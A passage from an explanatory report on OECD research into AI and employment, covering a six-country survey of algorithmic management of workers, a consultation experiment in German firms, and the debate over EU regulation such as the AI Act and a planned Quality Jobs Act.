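Interviewees often credited consultation with making AI projects succeed. In the survey, workers whose employers had consulted staff were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to say that AI had improved their performance, according to Capgemini. Consultation may not have caused the improvement, since well-run firms may be better at both consulting staff and choosing AI.

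### The work that people expected to keep

Many interviewees believed people would always be better than AI at some tasks, especially those that needed empathy, social contact or judgement. A specialist at a British manufacturer thought AI might take ten to twenty years to match people on difficult judgement calls. A manager at a French energy company expected the real change sooner, as the technology matured between 2025 and 2030.

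Milanez acknowledged that the interviews did not cover generative AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and wrote that participants expected these new systems to intensify the patterns she had found. The OECD (2023) was similarly cautious when it titled its Employment Outlook chapter on AI and jobs "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)".

As of late 2026, one of her explanations for stable employment, that AI was too weak to replace people, is much less convincing for office work. The chatbots in her study failed when customers phrased a question unusually or had a new problem. Current models routinely handle both. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Her explanation that workers kept their jobs by moving to more complicated cases is also weaker, because AI can now handle many of those cases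 too. Milanez had noted the risk that better language software could turn partial automation of a task into full automation.

Firms also had reasons for keeping people that did not depend on AI's limitations. A manager at an insurer operating in France said the law barred AI from granting or refusing a mortgage without human involvement. An aerospace manufacturer wanted to keep a core of experienced inspectors who could tell when its inspection machine was wrong. Firms may also be slow to use AI for tasks it can do, and in the OECD's 2026 surveys few employers named AI as the main reason for staff cuts. The Canadian life insurer could probably now use AI for many of the complicated applications that kept its underwriters busy. The underwriters' jobs increasingly depend on whether the insurer, its customers and its regulators would accept the AI's decisions.

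## Software that manages workers, and whether consultation improves it

Milanez left personnel software out of her case studies, though worries about monitoring still came up in them. In 2025 she published two studies of such software. The first surveyed managers in six rich countries about how common it is. The second was an experiment in three German firms that tested whether consulting workers can improve their jobs while preserving the firm's productivity gains. The survey provides much stronger evidence than the experiment, although its headline figures depend on a very broad definition of the software.

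### Fifteen uses, many without AI

The survey asked about 15 uses of software in three groups, which the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a policy brief based on the results, lists in full:

| What the software does | Uses in the survey |
|---|---|
| Instructs workers | Allocates schedules; allocates activities; assigns clients; gives instructions for a task |
| Monitors workers | Tracks completion of work, working time, speed, location, fatigue or alertness, health and safety, and the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails |
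| Evaluates workers | Sets targets; rewards good performance; sanctions poor performance; keeps a leaderboard |

A firm counted as an adopter if it had a tool for any one of these, including software that only collects data about workers. An electronic time clock would therefore qualify, as would a rota program that follows a fixed rule, such as giving nobody more than five shifts in a row, though neither needs AI. A program that judges the tone of a phone call probably does need AI, but the headline figures count all three together, so they don't measure how many firms use AI to manage people.

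### What 6,000 managers reported

For the survey, the polling company Ipsos telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers between June and August 2024. Milanez and colleagues covered firms with at least 20 employees, sampled them by size and sector, and weighted the answers to represent such firms in each country. The survey excluded smaller firms, which probably have less need for software to coordinate staff.

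Adoption was highest in the United States and lowest in Japan. In the European countries, it ranged only from 76% in Italy to 81% in France.

| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any use | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

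Outside the United States, firms were more cautious about tools that collect sensitive data or affect a worker's pay or access to work. European firms often tracked hours and finished tasks, but only 6% monitored what workers said or wrote. The figure was 8% in Japan and 55% in the United States, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), the response from the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC). Across the six countries, firms used software to reward good work more often than to punish poor work (23% versus 14%).

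More than three-quarters of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight. This is odd, because if firms bought tools one at a time, many would have only two or three. American firms may buy large software packages that do nearly everything, or American managers may have been more willing to say yes to each question over the telephone. The gap between the United States and Europe is probably real, but the survey may not have measured its size accurately.

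Firms that didn't use software to manage workers most often gave cost as the reason. In Europe and Japan, the next most common reasons were resistance from staff and concern for workers. In the United States, the second most common reason was a lack of skills.

Among managers who used the tools, 60% said the quality of their decisions had improved. They had more information and more freedom to decide, and they made decisions faster. Milanez and colleagues also found that managers often said the tools had made their own jobs more satisfying. Sixty percent reported that the tools had increased their need for analytical skills, and 32% reported a greater need for social skills such as empathy and resolving conflicts.

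American managers commonly thought the software made decisions less biased, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to think it had no effect or increased bias.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%). Managers also said they could not follow the software's logic, or that it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health (27% each). Such problems were most common in the United States, where firms also used the most tools.

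Since 60% of these managers saw better decisions and about 64% saw a problem, at least 24% must have seen both. For example, a manager can find a performance dashboard useful and still be unable to explain to an employee how it calculated a score.

### Why surveys give different figures

In October 2026, a Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and some slightly larger companies found that 42% used AI or algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that 36% named performance monitoring as a current use. The 42% figure is far lower than the OECD's 79% for Europe, even though it also counts AI unrelated to managing people.

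Neither number is simply wrong. The OECD's figure is the right one for estimating how many firms above a certain size have handed any part of a manager's work to software, but it is a poor guide to how many workers have an "algorithmic boss", a phrase that suggests much more than a digital timesheet. Most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automating their decisions, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found, though they often make work more intense.

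The OECD acknowledges in its brief that its broad definition raises its figures, and it points readers to a 2025 European Commission study by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, who surveyed employees instead. A survey of employees would give a different number even with the same definition. Suppose ten firms each have 100 workers, and eight of them use scheduling software for half their staff. Then 80% of firms have adopted algorithmic management, but it affects only 40% of workers. Employees may also be unaware of software that monitors them in the background, and a manager may not know what other departments use.

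Surveying managers is a more serious problem when measuring the software's effects. The 60% who reported better decisions were judging their own decisions, and the survey did not ask the workers affected by them. The OECD suggests that workers may benefit too, because software could make decisions more consistent and objective. That is plausible for shift allocation, where favouritism is a common complaint, but the survey did not test it.

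The evidence from workers is less favourable. TUAC notes that Milanez and colleagues cite worker surveys linking algorithmic management to heavier workloads, more stress, lower trust and less job security. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, surveyed Nordic union members and found that those managed more by software had less autonomy and more stress. In Finland, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about the algorithms or felt able to influence their use. Aloisi and De Stefano, two labour law scholars, cite a study by the EU agency Eurofound that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion and conflict between work and family life.

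These are correlations, and employers may choose to monitor jobs that were already stressful. Union members may also be more critical of their employers than other workers are. Still, more than a quarter of the managers themselves saw a problem with health protection, so their answers are no reason to dismiss the workers' complaints.

### The experiment in three German firms

About 63% of firms in the survey said they consulted workers about the tools, but according to TUAC, they mainly consulted managers. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025), Milanez examined what consultation can achieve when ordinary workers take part.

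Milanez ran a laboratory experiment with workers inside three German manufacturing firms. The workers interacted with a simulated algorithmic management system, and changes to its design could affect both the firm's productivity and the quality of their jobs. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed how the system should work. Milanez found that these discussions can lead to agreement on a design that participants believe will preserve the productivity gains and improve job quality.

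The word "deem" matters because people can judge a system to be good for both sides before anyone has measured its effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a new system would raise output from 100 to 110 units an hour by setting a fast pace and giving workers no say in the order of their tasks. After consultation, everyone agrees on a version with more breaks and more choice, which they expect to produce 109 units. They might reasonably call this a win for both sides. In use, however, the revised system might produce only 103 units because the breaks take more time than expected, or 112 because rested workers make fewer mistakes. Finding out would require running both versions in comparable workshops for months and measuring output, errors, sick leave and resignations.

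Agreement is also easier in a simulation, because a manager who accepts a slower pace does not have to explain a missed production target, and a worker who accepts closer monitoring does not have to live with it. But the participants knew the work well, so their judgement of a design is worth more than an outsider's guess. A design that all of them reject would probably fail in practice, so their agreement is useful even though it can't establish how a design would affect productivity.

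Aloisi and De Stefano omit this qualification when they summarise the experiment as finding that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Milanez's claim is weaker, and she called for further research with more participants, sectors and countries to substantiate it.

The result is even harder to apply to firms without works councils. German law generally requires employers to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees. When a German manager consults a works council about such a system, both know that the council can hold it up. A manager at a non-union American firm can consult workers and then install the original version anyway. The experiment may therefore show only what consultation achieves when workers have bargaining power.

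A works council may not be enough either. INCODING, a research project on algorithmic management, studied two German companies and found that neither company's works council could analyse and shape the technology. One was an industrial firm whose software changed the sequence of orders without making the work more intense. The other was a delivery service whose app matched orders with drivers. Its works council claimed that management was informally using the data to discipline workers, which management strongly denied.

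The simulation may explain the result of Milanez's experiment. Works councils usually have to judge a system from a supplier's description or after the firm has bought it. If participants can change the design and see how that affects the work, they need less technical knowledge to object to it. Comparing councils with and without a simulation would test this, and would give employers more practical guidance than the general advice to consult.

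### Consultation, bargaining or less regulation

The OECD's brief, which names Milanez as its contact, recommends consulting workers because this lets them raise problems early and makes them more likely to accept new technology. It also recommends that governments enforce existing law, and that they find and close gaps in the rules on automated decisions. Enforcement requires labour and data protection authorities with enough capacity. The brief mentions ideas under debate in Europe, such as a right to information and bans on collecting certain data, but does not endorse a particular law.

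TUAC sees the same survey as proof of an "urgent need" for protection. It welcomed the OECD's support for collective bargaining but thought the recommendations were too weak. Its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, said the OECD "stops short of addressing the fundamental power imbalance these technologies create".

The survey supports TUAC on how widespread the tools are and on the problems managers see. It gives less support to the charge of "unchecked" spread, because nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. That figure counts safeguards whether or not they are effective, and the OECD says more research is needed on how well they work.

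Employers' organisations see less need for new law. BusinessEurope (2023), which represents employers across the EU, argued in a position paper that the risks depend very much on how a firm uses the technology. It said the technology can improve safety as well as productivity, for example by keeping workers away from hazardous tasks, and wanted to leave room for companies and for agreements between employers and unions. Its position had changed little by January 2026, when BusinessEurope (2026) told the European Commission that "quality jobs are a result of competitiveness". Germany's main employers' federation, the BDA, said more bluntly in its *Position paper on the European Commission’s proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that numerous EU and national rules already cover algorithmic management and that the EU must not add more bureaucracy.

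In Europe, 6% of firms monitor workers' conversations, compared with 55% in the United States. If European law explains the difference, unions can argue that regulation works, but employers can reply that Europe already has it. The OECD lists regulation, attitudes and dialogue between employers and workers as possible reasons for the low use of intrusive tools, but the survey can't separate their effects.

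### What EU law covers

The employers are right that several laws apply. But each covers only part of the problem:

| EU law | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Treats some AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires human oversight and information for workers | Software that does not count as AI |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Limits the use of personal data and some automated decisions | Unreasonable targets or schedules that rest on lawfully collected data |
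| Platform Work Directive | Gives people a right to information, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them | Everyone who does not work through a digital platform |

A warehouse might use software that counts the parcels each employee packs and raises the target by 5% whenever most of the team meets it. The software follows a fixed formula, so it may fall outside the AI Act. The employees don't work through a platform, so EU rules on platform work don't cover them. If the firm has a lawful reason to count parcels, data protection law barely addresses whether the target is humane. General health and safety law, national rules and any works council's rights still apply, but no EU law specifically regulates this kind of management.

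Even where the AI Act applies, it requires less of employers than of the companies that supply the systems. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Pape (2026) notes that employers only have to inform workers before using a high-risk system and ensure human oversight. They don't have to seek the workers' views or agreement. The GDPR's rules on when employers may monitor staff are also open to interpretation.

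On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament (2025) asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces, with rules on transparency, human oversight and consultation, and protection for workers' autonomy and mental health. The Commission replied on 10 March 2026 (European Commission, *Quality in employment and working conditions*, 2026). It promised a legislative act but, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, kept its intentions vague until it had finished consulting unions and employers.

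The European Commission was already considering algorithmic management for its planned Quality Jobs Act, a wider proposal on working conditions, and had begun consulting unions and employers on the act on 4 December 2025. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026), published on 20 July, lists algorithmic management as one of five priorities. The aim is to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) explained that in late August it was still unclear whether the act would be one directive or several. The second consultation closed on 28 September.

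European unions want a separate directive on AI and algorithms at work. *Quality Jobs Act* (2025), a list of demands from the European Trade Union Confederation, would oblige employers to disclose how their systems work and involve unions in decisions to use them, and would let workers challenge and overturn a system's decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano would also ban intrusive surveillance, require employers to suspend harmful systems and hold them responsible for software they buy. This last rule would matter to works councils like the one at the Austrian steel manufacturer in Milanez's case studies, which could not change a machine the firm had bought ready-made.

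They disagree with the OECD's brief mainly over consultation. They argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence, so unions should be able to bargain over whether and how a firm introduces it. Milanez's experiment does not show which position is right, because it included works councils whose rights go beyond being heard and did not compare them with workers who could only offer an opinion.

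The deadline for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law passed on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president responsible for the Quality Jobs Act, hoped the Commission would adopt that proposal in early December as well. Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so employees in ordinary firms would probably wait years for any new rights under it.
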